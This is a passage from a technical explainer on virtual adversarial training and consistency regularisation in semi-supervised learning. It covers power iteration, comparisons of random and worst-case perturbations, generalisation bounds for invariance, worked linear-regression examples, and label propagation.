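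3. Rescale this gradient to length ε and use it as r.
4. Compute the divergence between f(x) and f(x + r), and backpropagate to get its gradient with respect to the network's parameters.

The gradient in step 4 treats r as a constant, although r depends on the parameters. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. They found this dependence so volatile that including it prevented effective regularisation. They also held the clean output f(x) fixed, which improved generalisation further. Training thus moves the perturbed output towards the clean one, whereas the Π-model pulls both outputs towards each other. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 labels and also found it important to hold the clean output fixed.

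With K power iterations, each training step takes K + 2 backpropagations: one for the labelled loss, K to find the direction and one for the penalty. For K = 1, this is at most three times the computation of ordinary training.

### Why one iteration is enough

One step of power iteration seems to suffice here, though the method usually takes many. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Miyato and colleagues measured test errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four iterations. They infer that the largest eigenvalue is far larger than the second, but caution that this may not hold for every model and dataset.

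The structure of H offers another explanation. Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016), in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*, identify H as a Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how strongly a probability distribution responds to a change in some quantity, here the input. In terms of the class probabilities,

H = Σₖ (1/fₖ) ∇fₖ ∇fₖᵀ,

where ∇fₖ is the vector of derivatives of fₖ with respect to the input. The probabilities always sum to one, so these vectors sum to zero, and with C classes at most C − 1 of them are independent. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, use this to show that the output responds, to second order, in fewer directions than there are classes. For CIFAR-10 that means at most nine directions out of 3,072.

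The first multiplication by H removes every component of d outside those nine directions. Even if all nine eigenvalues were equal, one iteration would therefore raise the penalty from that of a typical random direction to the maximum, so the good results with K = 1 do not show that a single eigenvalue dominates.

Newer work uses the same approximation. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) uses it to choose augmentations for radio signals. *CPDA* (2026) adds the virtual adversarial penalty when adapting a time-series classifier from labelled data to unlabelled data with a different source.

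### Logistic regression by hand

In logistic regression, the probability of the first of two classes is p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)), where w is a vector of weights. The gradient of the divergence with respect to r is (p′ − p)w, where p′ is the probability at x + r. Differentiating once more at r = 0 gives

H = p(1 − p) wwᵀ.

This matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, p(1 − p)‖w‖², and its eigenvector points along w. The penalty is therefore about

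½ ε² p(1 − p) ‖w‖².

If w = (3, 4) and the input has p = 0.5, then H has rows (2.25, 3) and (3, 4). One power iteration from d = (1, 0) gives Hd = (2.25, 3). Dividing this by its length, 3.75, gives (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the direction of w. Any other starting direction that isn't perpendicular to w would also reach it in one step, apart from the sign.

With ε = 0.1, the approximate penalty is ½ × 0.01 × 0.25 × 25 ≈ 0.031. This is close to the exact divergence of 0.0309, found by moving the input 0.1 along w, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.622. The penalty is greatest near the decision boundary, where p = 0.5. At p = 0.99, the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0099 and the penalty falls to 0.0012, about 25 times less.

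The pattern is similar with more than two classes. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest eigenvalue of this matrix to measure how easily a classifier can be fooled. The paper derives an upper bound on this eigenvalue that is proportional to the largest value of fₖ(1 − fₖ), which is small when the model is confident.

The choice of divergence affects how quickly the penalty shrinks as predictions become more confident. The Π-model's squared difference, summed over both classes, would also be about 0.031 for this perturbation at p = 0.5, but only 0.00005 at p = 0.99. It contains the square of p(1 − p) because it lacks the factors 1/fₖ in H. The KL penalty therefore shrinks more slowly. This difference may not matter much in practice. Terjék replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between the scores that the network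 converts into probabilities, and drew ε at random between 1 and 10 instead of fixing it at 8. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.46% to 83.54%, an improvement he does not consider very significant.

The sign of r also matters unless ε is tiny. The quadratic approximation gives w and −w the same value, and a random start is equally likely to lead to either. At p = 0.99, the exact divergence is 0.0015 for a step of 0.1 towards the boundary and 0.0011 for a step of the same size away from it. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) therefore modifies the algorithm to compute both divergences and keep the sign that gives the larger one.

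### How little a random direction does

Miyato and colleagues call the same method without power iteration random perturbation training. It perturbs each input by a random vector of length ε. In d dimensions, the squared coordinates of a random unit vector sum to one, so each averages 1/d. The expected penalty is therefore

ε² trace(H)/(2d),

where the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. The most sensitive direction gives ½ε²λ₁, which is larger by a factor of dλ₁/trace(H). With one nonzero eigenvalue, this factor is d, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With nine equal ones, it is 341.

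Suppose the logistic model above had 3,072 inputs but ignored all except the first two. At p = 0.5, the worst perturbation of length 0.1 would still produce a KL divergence of 0.031, while a random one of the same length would produce about 0.00001 on average. This is because a random vector in 3,072 dimensions typically has only 1/√3072, or about 2%, of its length along any given direction.

Measurements on real classifiers agree with this. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) finds that state-of-the-art networks withstand random noise far larger than the worst-case perturbation, typically by a factor of about the square root of the input dimension, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved bounds for nonlinear classifiers that depend on how sharply the decision boundary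 curves. Grementieri and Fioresi moved MNIST images along directions in which the network's output does not change. The images soon became unrecognisable, but the network still classified them with high confidence. Random noise lies almost entirely along such directions, so penalising the output changes it causes mostly targets changes that would not have occurred anyway.

A larger α or ε can make up for this weakness. With two classes, H has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so its trace equals λ₁. For small ε, the two expected penalties then differ only by the constant factor d, and multiplying α by d would make them equal. Abbas and colleagues point out that with more classes, random perturbation training penalises the sum of the eigenvalues, while virtual adversarial training penalises only the largest. No constant factor makes the two penalties equal in that case.

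Random directions give noisier gradients even if the average penalties are equal. With one nonzero eigenvalue, the penalty from a single random direction has a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean. Power iteration removes this variation because every starting vector leads to the same direction, up to sign.

In a two-class experiment in the 2015 paper, Miyato and colleagues placed 16 labelled points on two crescents or two circles, embedded them in 100 dimensions and trained a small network. Random perturbation training found a sensible boundary for the crescents but not for the circles, while adversarial and virtual adversarial training found one for both. Since the expected penalties of random perturbation training and virtual adversarial training are proportional when there are two classes and ε is small, the difference between them must come from random perturbation's noisier gradients,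 its weaker penalty, or perturbations too large for the approximation. Miyato and colleagues also warn that a smooth model can still have a bad boundary. Weight penalties, dropout and random perturbations could all make the model as smooth around the training points as virtual adversarial training did, but only by flattening it everywhere, which reduced accuracy.

### Random against worst-case directions in experiments

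Miyato and colleagues tested on MNIST how much the direction of the perturbation matters, using all 60,000 labels and a network with four hidden layers that could not exploit the arrangement of the pixels. The average test error over ten runs was 1.11% without a penalty, 0.84% with random perturbations, 0.71% with adversarial training (perturbations limited by length, as in virtual adversarial training) and 0.64% with virtual adversarial training. Random perturbations achieved more than half of the total improvement. The advantage of the virtual label over the true one is small, seven test images in 10,000, but surprising because virtual adversarial training makes less use of the labels. The network was trained with every label available, so its predictions on the training images were presumably almost always right, and relying on them lost little.

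They also compared random and virtual adversarial perturbations in other settings, using the same network for both methods within each setting:

| Test error (%) | Random perturbation | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| MNIST, 1,000 labels | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| MNIST, 100 labels | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 18.56 | 14.87 |
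| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 8.41 | 6.83 |

The difference on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels is 3.7 percentage points, many times the standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.13. The MNIST comparison with 1,000 labels shows little, because the results for random perturbations had a standard deviation of 0.54 over three runs. With 100 labels, choosing the direction made training more accurate and much more reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for virtual adversarial perturbations and 1.30 for random ones.

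Less noisy gradients do not fully explain why virtual adversarial training does better than random perturbation training. Miyato and colleagues measured the random variation of the penalty's gradient relative to its mean on MNIST, and found it was up to three times as large with random directions as with virtual adversarial ones. They then averaged the gradients from nine random directions at every step, which cuts the variation due to the directions to a third, and gave random perturbation training its best weight, α = 7. Random perturbation training still did worse than virtual adversarial training with α = 1 and one direction.

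This experiment used ε = 2 for both methods, which did not make the penalties equally strong. MNIST images have 784 pixels and ten classes, so if the second-order approximation held, the random penalty would need a weight of at least 784/9 ≈ 87 to match. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the direction from that of a stronger penalty. The main MNIST comparison is fairer in this respect because Miyato and colleagues tried values of ε from 1 to 50 for random perturbations and from 0.05 to 5 for virtual adversarial ones. Random perturbations still gave more errors. Increasing ε strengthens the random penalty, but it also moves the input much further.

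Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, made a similar comparison with image transformations. Their method uses the same power iteration to choose an affine transformation (a combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing) together with additive noise. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 11.70%, compared with 12.71% for random transformations and noise of the same size. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, it was 3.10%, compared with 6.06%. Choosing the perturbation helped, especially on SVHN, even though a random affine transformation, which has only six parameters, is much less likely to miss the sensitive directions than random pixel noise is.

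### How large should the perturbation be?

For small ε, the penalty is about ½αε²λ₁, so only the product αε² matters, and doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling α. Miyato and colleagues therefore fixed α at 1 in their benchmark experiments and tuned only ε. The best ε on MNIST was 2.

Miyato and colleagues also examined the perturbed images generated by models trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different values of ε. With small values, the perturbed images were hard to tell from the originals. At the value that worked best on CIFAR-10, the images were "on the verge of total corruption". Accuracy declined at larger values, which they attribute to the model smoothing its output over images that no longer look natural.

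So on CIFAR-10 the method works best with perturbations much larger than those for which its derivation is reliable. The algorithm uses a step of length 10⁻⁶ to find the most sensitive direction, then moves much further along it. The curvature at x does not determine how the network behaves at that distance, so another direction may change the output more. The method's success is better evidence that this way of choosing perturbations is useful than that it finds the worst case.

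Suzuki and Sato measured the effect of ε with a different network, also using entropy minimisation. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 13.68% with ε = 6, 14.31% with ε = 10, and 13.26% when they raised ε gradually from zero to 10 during training. They note that the maximisation always returns a perturbation of length ε, so with a fixed ε the penalty compares x only with points on the surface of a ball around it. Raising ε gradually also covers points inside the ball.

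They argue that every choice of ε has a drawback, because a small ball leaves two distant images of the same class unconnected, while a large one may cross into another class. They therefore prefer transformations that keep the image realistic. *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the perturbed inputs stay too close to the originals. It searches instead in a latent space, a compressed representation of the images, where a small step can change many pixels together.

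## Can it be proved that invariance lowers generalisation error?

When every training input has a label, invariance can be proved to lower generalisation error for some simple models, but mostly not for deep networks. The most general theorems bound the generalisation gap of almost any learner, but the bounds are too large to be useful for images. Other theorems give the exact amount of error that an invariance removes, mostly in linear regression.

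### Cells in which the loss hardly varies

If a new example resembles a training example and the model's loss is similar on both, the training loss is a good guide to the loss on the new one. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turn this idea into a theorem. They divide the space of all input–label pairs into K cells, without looking at the training data. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the loss at each training example differs by at most ε from the loss anywhere else in its cell. If losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

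|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The proof compares the loss on each new example with the loss on training examples in the same cell, and these differ by at most ε. The share of training examples in a cell also differs from the cell's true probability, and the square root bounds the sum of these differences over all cells. With 1,000 cells, 50,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.17.

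Smoothness reduces ε, because if the loss changes by at most c per unit of distance, cells of width γ give ε = cγ. Xu and Mannor bound c for a network with d layers by (αβ)ᵈ, where α limits the sum of the absolute weights into each unit and β is the maximum slope of the activation function. If αβ = 2, the bound for ten layers is 1,024. A small consistency penalty doesn't establish robustness in this sense, because it averages over sampled perturbations, whereas ε is a maximum over the whole cell.

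The larger problem is K, which grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Even splitting each pixel's range in half gives 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶ cells for MNIST and 2³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁹²⁵ for CIFAR-10. With M = 1, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 1.4K. Assuming that the data lie on a manifold reduces K, but not enough. A 20-dimensional manifold with ten intervals per dimension still has 10²⁰ cells.

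Xu and Mannor acknowledged this weakness. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) replaces their bound with one that depends only on the training examples. The new bound was exponentially smaller in simulations on common datasets. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that the new bound leaves the ε term unchanged, and that a model can generalise well even if the algorithm that produced it is not robust.

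These theorems also bound the generalisation gap, not the error itself. A classifier that always predicts "cat" gets a very small bound on CIFAR-10, because its loss is the same on all examples of a class, so ten cells with ε = 0 suffice. The theorems also do not assume that perturbations preserve labels. A model that ignores a change which alters the label can still satisfy the theorem, and its mistakes then appear in the training loss too.

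Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for the gap to vanish as n grows. But this form only requires that, for nearly all new samples, the average loss doesn't exceed the training loss by much. That is close to the definition of generalising, so the equivalence doesn't show that a model must be smooth around its training inputs.

### Margins and transformations

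For a classifier, the relevant distance is the margin, or how far a training input can move before the predicted class changes. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) uses the network's Jacobian to give a lower bound on the margin. Suppose that the training input's output for the correct class exceeds every other output by at least a, and that at every input the Jacobian stretches vectors by at most a factor of L. Moving the input a distance r changes the difference between two outputs by at most √2·L·r, so the prediction can't change within a distance of a/(√2·L).

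Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, combine this with Xu and Mannor's theorem. If every training input has a margin of at least γ and there are C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ

gap ≤ √(2 ln 2 · C · N(γ/2)/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n),

where N(γ/2) is the number of balls of radius γ/2 needed to cover the input space. (They multiply a by √2 where dividing is correct, which doubles the margin but leaves the form of the bound intact.) A smaller Jacobian widens the margin and so reduces the number of balls, provided that the lead a does not shrink with it. Halving all the outputs halves both a and L and gains nothing. The small-noise penalty derived earlier also targets the Jacobian, but only on average and only at the training inputs, whereas this theorem needs a limit that holds everywhere.

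Invariance to a set of transformations can reduce the bound further. Sokolić and colleagues assume that every possible input is a base input altered by one of T transformations, that none of these changes the label, and that the classifier gives exactly the same output for all T versions. Then only the base inputs need to be covered. If the transformations move inputs far enough apart and do not shrink the distances between them, covering the full space takes at least T times as many balls. The invariant classifier's bound is therefore smaller by a factor of up to √T.

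They illustrate this with 16 × 16 images of a cross, a circle, a corner and a curve. There are 256 ways to shift such an image with wrap-around, so invariance to shifts reduces the bound by a factor of 16. Invariance to quarter-turns doesn't help with the cross and the circle, which look the same after a quarter-turn.

For photographs, the reduction is tiny compared with the bound. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, with or without mirroring, give 50 transformations. Dividing the number of cells for CIFAR-10 by 50 lowers it from about 10⁹²⁵ to 10⁹²³.

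The predicted ratio fits experiments better than the size of the bound suggests. Sokolić and colleagues trained a network with built-in rotation invariance and an ordinary one on MNIST digits at 2, 4 or 8 random orientations. The ratio of their generalisation gaps was roughly √T, though larger with few training images and smaller with many, perhaps because the ordinary network learned some of the invariance from the data. On CIFAR-10 they penalised the squared difference between a network's internal features for an image and its transformed copy. Accuracy rose from 76.74% to 79.08% with 5,000 labelled images, and from 93.65% to 94.50% with 50,000.

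### When averaging must help

A smaller upper bound on error does not prove a smaller error. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) make this point in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* about earlier work that compared worst cases. Such comparisons show at most that the invariant model does better on some data distribution. On the distributions found in practice, ordinary training might already find a nearly invariant model.

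Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, obtain a real improvement by assuming more. Their transformations form a group, which means that any two can be combined or undone within the set, as with quarter-turns. They also assume that a transformed example is exactly as probable as the original. For any function f of an example X, let f̄(X) be the average of f(gX) over all transformations g in the group. The two functions have the same mean, and

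Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)],

where Var_g is the variance over random transformations of one example. Averaging therefore never increases the variance, and it reduces it unless f is already invariant. Chen and colleagues apply this to the loss and its gradient. Training on randomly transformed copies minimises the averaged loss, so the fitted parameters depend less on which examples happened to be in the training set.

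The theorem assumes that the transformations leave the input distribution exactly unchanged, which is a much stronger assumption than label preservation. For rotations, it requires upside-down photographs to be as common as upright ones. If the transformed distribution differs from the original, averaging over transformations introduces a bias that can outweigh the reduction in variance. Adding random or adversarial noise can't leave the distribution exactly unchanged, so the theorem doesn't cover the Gaussian noise in the Π-model or the perturbations in virtual adversarial training.

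Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the benefit for a single predictor. Suppose that the input distribution and the true function are both invariant under a group. Any predictor f is the sum of its average over the group, f̄, and a remainder f⊥ that averages to zero. The difference between f̄ and the true function is invariant, so it is uncorrelated with f⊥, and for squared error

error(f) − error(f̄) = E‖f⊥(X)‖².

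For example, let f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂, and suppose that flipping the sign of x₂ never affects the true output. Averaging the predictions for x₂ and −x₂ gives 3x₁. If x₂ has variance 1, this lowers the squared error by exactly 4, however the true output depends on x₁.

This result also applies to deep networks. If its assumptions hold, averaging a trained network's outputs over all transformed copies of an input lowers the squared error unless the network is already invariant. Sokolić and colleagues tried something similar on CIFAR-10, although their shifts, flips and changes of scale do not form a group. Without the penalty, averaging the predictions for about 80 copies of each test image raised accuracy from 93.65% to 94.26%.

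Training with a consistency penalty, by contrast, reduces f⊥ but also changes the average f̄, and the equation doesn't determine whether the new average is better or worse than the old one.

### Fifty inputs, forty of them irrelevant

In linear regression we can calculate the whole effect, including the change in f̄. Suppose the learner has n = 100 labelled examples, each with 50 independent standard normal inputs. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance 1, but 40 of the weights are zero, so the output is invariant to any change in those 40 inputs.

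Least squares estimates the weights from the n × d matrix of inputs, X. The errors in the weights have covariance (XᵀX)⁻¹, and for these inputs the average of that matrix is the identity divided by n − d − 1. On a new example, the expected squared error exceeds the noise variance by the sum of the variances of the d weights:

excess error = d/(n − d − 1).

With all 50 inputs, the excess error is 50/49 ≈ 1.02, slightly more than the noise itself. If the invariance is built into the learner, the 40 irrelevant inputs get zero weight and only ten weights are estimated, so the excess error is 10/89 ≈ 0.11. A consistency penalty has the same effect if its coefficient is very large and its perturbations move the 40 inputs in every direction, because the penalty is then zero only when all 40 weights are zero.

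The advantage is greatest when the number of examples barely exceeds the number of input variables. At n = 52, the excess error is 50 without invariance and 0.24 with it.

Averaging after training recovers only part of this. By Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem for linear regression, the benefit is σ² dim A/(n − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance and dim A is the number of independent weight directions that averaging removes. Here the benefit is 40/49 ≈ 0.82, which leaves an excess error of 10/49 ≈ 0.20. Imposing the invariance during training reduces the error further because the learner also estimates the ten relevant weights more accurately when it doesn't have to estimate the other 40 from the same data.

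### When the ignored inputs matter

Now let the 40 inputs affect the output after all, contributing a signal of total variance b. A learner that ignores them misses this signal, which also acts as extra noise when it estimates the other ten weights. Its excess error is

b + (1 + b) · 10/(n − 11).

Setting this equal to the excess error with all the inputs, 50/(n − 51), gives b = 40/(n − 51). The false invariance lowers the error when b is below that value and raises it when b is above.

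| Excess error | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 inputs used | 1.02 | 0.053 |
| 40 inputs ignored, b = 0 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 40 inputs ignored, b = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Break-even value of b | 0.82 | 0.042 |

With 100 examples, ignoring the 40 inputs lowers generalisation error even if they carry a signal four-fifths as large as the noise. The signal can be at most about 4% of the noise for this to hold with 1,000 examples. The error from the missing signal stays about the same as n grows, while the variance saved by estimating fewer weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. When data are scarce, an invariance can therefore lower error even if it doesn't preserve labels, so a gain measured on a small labelled set doesn't prove that the invariance is true.

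The generalisation gap is misleading here. With b = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the learner that uses every input has an expected training error of 0.95 and a test error of 1.05, a gap of 0.10. The learner that ignores 40 inputs has errors of 1.49 and 1.52, a gap of 0.03. The false invariance cuts the gap by more than two-thirds but raises the error on new data by 44%, so a bound on the gap alone isn't enough to distinguish such an invariance from a true one.

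### A penalty against ordinary augmentation

Much of the harm at n = 1,000 comes from enforcing the invariance exactly. A consistency penalty with a moderate coefficient only shrinks the 40 weights. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compares such a penalty with ordinary data augmentation.

They begin with label-preserving augmentations. Let d_aug be the number of input dimensions that the augmentation perturbs. Yang and colleagues hold the inputs fixed and average only over the noise in the labels, which makes the formulas slightly simpler than those above. With exact consistency, the excess error is

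(d − d_aug)σ²/n,

and with ordinary augmentation it is

(d − d_aug + d′)σ²/n,

where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug. The penalty removes the perturbed dimensions from the problem, while ordinary augmentation may continue to fit noise in them.

How much noise least squares fits on the augmented data depends on the augmentation. If the copies flip the signs of the irrelevant inputs and keep the same labels, the effects of those inputs cancel between each original and its copy, so least squares gives them zero weight and d′ = 0. If the copies instead double the irrelevant inputs, nothing cancels and some noise remains in the weights. The consistency penalty works equally well in both cases, because either change alters the output unless the weights on the irrelevant inputs are zero.

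Let m² be the average squared change that the augmentation makes to the true output. Yang and colleagues bound the excess error at the best penalty weight by (d − d_aug)σ²/n plus a term proportional to mσ/√n. Both terms vanish as n grows. Ordinary augmentation has an excess error of at least m² at any n, because it trains on labels that are wrong for the augmented copies. The penalty never assigns labels to the copies, so lowering its weight can correct for an augmentation that changes the output. The best weight depends on m, which is unknown in practice, so one has to tune the weight on labelled data.

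Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The bound is proportional to √((d − d_aug)/n), so it too depends only on the dimensions that the augmentation doesn't alter. The theorem assumes that the true function is itself a network of this form, that training finds the best possible fit, and that each hidden unit responds identically to an input and its copies. It also gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove a strict advantage.

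They compared the penalty with ordinary augmentation on CIFAR-100, using 10,000 labelled images and a much deeper network. With seven augmented copies of each image, ordinary augmentation reached 69.40% accuracy. The penalty reached 68.63% at a weight of 1, 70.56% at 5 and 68.65% at 20, so it was more accurate only when the weight was well chosen. The theory for the hidden-layer network predicts that the penalty has a larger advantage with fewer copies, and its advantage was 2.1 percentage points with one copy of each image and 1.0 with fifteen.

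*Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) extends the exact calculations beyond linear models to random-feature regression, in which the first layer of a network has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the last layer. The paper finds that augmentation adds a regularisation term that acts most strongly on the features that vary most across augmented copies. The analysis covers transformations that change the target as well as those that preserve it, but it requires the mean and variance of the augmented copies to change smoothly with the data. Because the first layer is not trained, the analysis does not show how augmentation shapes the features of a deep network.

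### Models that cannot represent the invariance

Even a true invariance can do harm if the available models can't express it. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) study this problem for two-class learning in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*. The PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework concerns how many examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given probability on any distribution. This number depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way.

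Shao and colleagues assume throughout that transformations preserve the true labels. They group each input with all its transformed versions into an orbit and define two smaller versions of the VC dimension. The first counts only inputs from different orbits, and the second also requires the classifiers to give every input in an orbit the same label. For example, if the inputs are k photographs, each in r orientations, and the classifiers can label every version independently, the ordinary VC dimension is rk but both new dimensions are k.

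Suppose first that some available classifier is correct on all originals and all transformed copies. Augmentation then reduces the number of examples needed, but not always to the minimum. The number needed with augmentation depends on the dimension that only counts orbits, while the number the best possible learner needs depends on the one that also requires consistency. Shao and colleagues construct cases where the first dimension is arbitrarily large and the second is zero.

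If no available classifier is correct on both originals and copies, augmentation can raise the error. Let the natural inputs be 1 and 2, equally common and both with label 0, and let the transformation flip the sign without changing the label. Suppose only two classifiers are available. A assigns label 1 to negative numbers and 0 to positive ones, while B assigns label 1 to the number 1 and 0 to everything else. Training on the originals selects A, which makes no errors on them. On the augmented set {1, 2, −1, −2}, A makes two errors and B only one, so training selects B, which is wrong on half of all natural inputs. Shao and colleagues prove that in such cases an optimal learner has to distinguish originals from copies.

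A large neural network can probably represent most of the invariances that people want, so the first case looks more relevant to image classification. But such a network can also fit arbitrary labels to huge numbers of unrelated images. Even when all orientations of an image count as one orbit, guarantees based on the number of orbits are too weak to explain why deep networks generalise from the amounts of data they receive.

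### Bounds based on information and stability

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, avoid counting cells or labellings. They bound the average gap between a model's loss on new, unaltered examples and its loss on an augmented training set. Let S be the n original training examples, E a random set of k transformations applied to each, and W the trained weights. The bound is

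|average gap| ≤ R [ √(2 KL(P ‖ P_aug)) + √(2 I(S; W)/n) + (1/n) Σᵢ E√(2 Iᵢ(E; W)/k) ].

The number R limits how widely the loss fluctuates, and is ½ for any loss between 0 and 1. The three terms in the brackets measure different risks:

- KL(P ‖ P_aug) is the divergence between the distribution of the original examples and that of the augmented ones.
- I(S; W) is the mutual information between the training set and the weights, which is high when the model memorises its examples.
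- Iᵢ(E; W) measures how much the weights reveal about the particular transformations drawn, given training example i.

The first term doesn't shrink with more data. If an augmentation leaves half the images unchanged and turns the other half into images that never occur naturally, the divergence is ln 2, and this term alone adds 0.59 to the bound for a loss between 0 and 1. The term is zero if the original distribution is exactly invariant, as Chen and colleagues assume.

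Bouyahia and colleagues relate all three terms to the greatest distance that any transformation can move an input. Small transformations keep the augmented data realistic but do little to prevent memorisation, while large ones reduce the dependence on individual examples but shift the distribution more. In their experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the bound followed the measured gap under small rotations and shifts. The second term is a problem for deep networks because mutual information with millions of weights is hard to estimate and can be infinite if training is deterministic. A sharper version of the bound uses the information about each example separately.

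Labels may also be wrong before augmentation, and every augmented copy of a mislabelled image then repeats the error. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, derive sufficient conditions for augmentation to help or harm in this setting. They conclude that it amplifies uncertainty during learning and makes the trained model less stable.

Stability is also the basis of a July 2026 analysis of how many labels augmentation can save. Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, treats a fixed collection of inputs as a graph and links two of them strongly if they are likely to arise as augmentations of the same image. Only n_L of the inputs have labels. The learner fits those labels while keeping its scores similar across strong links, which is a form of consistency penalty. Removing one label changes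 the fitted score at that input by at most an amount proportional to 1/n_L. From this, Oberman derives the bound

expected error ≤ C/n_L + R_DA.

The second term is proportional to the total weight of the links between inputs with different labels, with a small correction for uneven links within a class. It is zero if the augmentations never mix classes. In that case, increasing the number of labels from 100 to 400 cuts the bound to a quarter, whereas the usual supervised rate of 1/√n_L would only halve it. As labels were added in a controlled experiment, the loss that the learner minimises levelled off at a floor set by the links between classes, as the bound predicts, but the classification error kept falling.

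This bound covers error on the unlabelled inputs already in the collection, not new ones, so it isn't yet a bound on generalisation error. The links are also fixed in advance, whereas a deep network changes its features as it trains. Above all, C is proportional to the number of separate groups in the graph, and the fast rate requires these groups to be similar in size. If augmentations connect each photograph only to its own copies, there are as many groups as photographs and the bound guarantees nothing. The reduction in labels needed depends on augmentations that link different photographs of the same class.

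## How can agreement on unlabelled inputs spread correct labels?

Consistency can spread labels to unlabelled inputs if chains of neighbouring inputs connect the members of each class. Suppose we link neighbouring photographs in a set of 10,000 from two classes, and the links form 20 separate connected groups. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the photographs, but only 2²⁰, about a million, give every linked pair the same label. One labelled photograph per group then determines the labels of all the others.

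Labels spread this way are correct only if no group mixes classes, which is the cluster assumption. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Training* that one class may still occupy several clusters. The assumption that realistic inputs lie near a manifold matters because distances between raw images can become almost meaningless in thousands of dimensions. Under this assumption, two images are close if a short path along the manifold connects them.

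### Label propagation on a graph

Label propagation, which Zhu and Ghahramani introduced in 2002, builds the links explicitly. Each pair of inputs gets a weight Wᵢⱼ that is large when they are close. Labelled inputs have the value +1 or −1 and the rest start at zero. The algorithm then repeatedly replaces each unlabelled value with the weighted average of its neighbours' values,

f(xᵢ) ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) / Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ,

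while the labelled values stay fixed. The values settle at the function that minimises Σ Wᵢⱼ(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))² among those that fit the labels. This is a consistency penalty that compares neighbouring inputs instead of perturbed copies.

In a row of six inputs, the first is labelled +1 and the last −1. All links have weight 1 except the middle one, which crosses a sparse region and has weight 0.1. The values settle at 1, 0.86, 0.71, −0.71, −0.86 and −1. Most of the change occurs across the weak link, and the sign of each value gives the right cluster. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou, in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, also explain the values using a random walk that follows links with probability proportional to their weight. An input's value is high if a walk starting there will probably reach a +1 label before a −1 label.

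Consistency training uses augmentations instead of distances between inputs, which is useful for images and text, where a good distance is hard to define. Ghosh and Thiery point out that the consistency penalty must cover the labelled inputs as well as the unlabelled ones, because otherwise label information cannot spread from the labelled inputs.

### Expansion

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turn this picture into theorems about classifiers. Let B(x) be the set of all points within a small distance r of some augmentation of x. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets overlap:

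N(x) = {x′ : B(x) ∩ B(x′) ≠ ∅}.

For example, two photographs of cats are neighbours if a crop of one is nearly identical to a crop of the other. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains every neighbour of every input in V.

Let Pᵢ be the distribution of inputs in class i. It satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a has

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c·Pᵢ(V), 1}.

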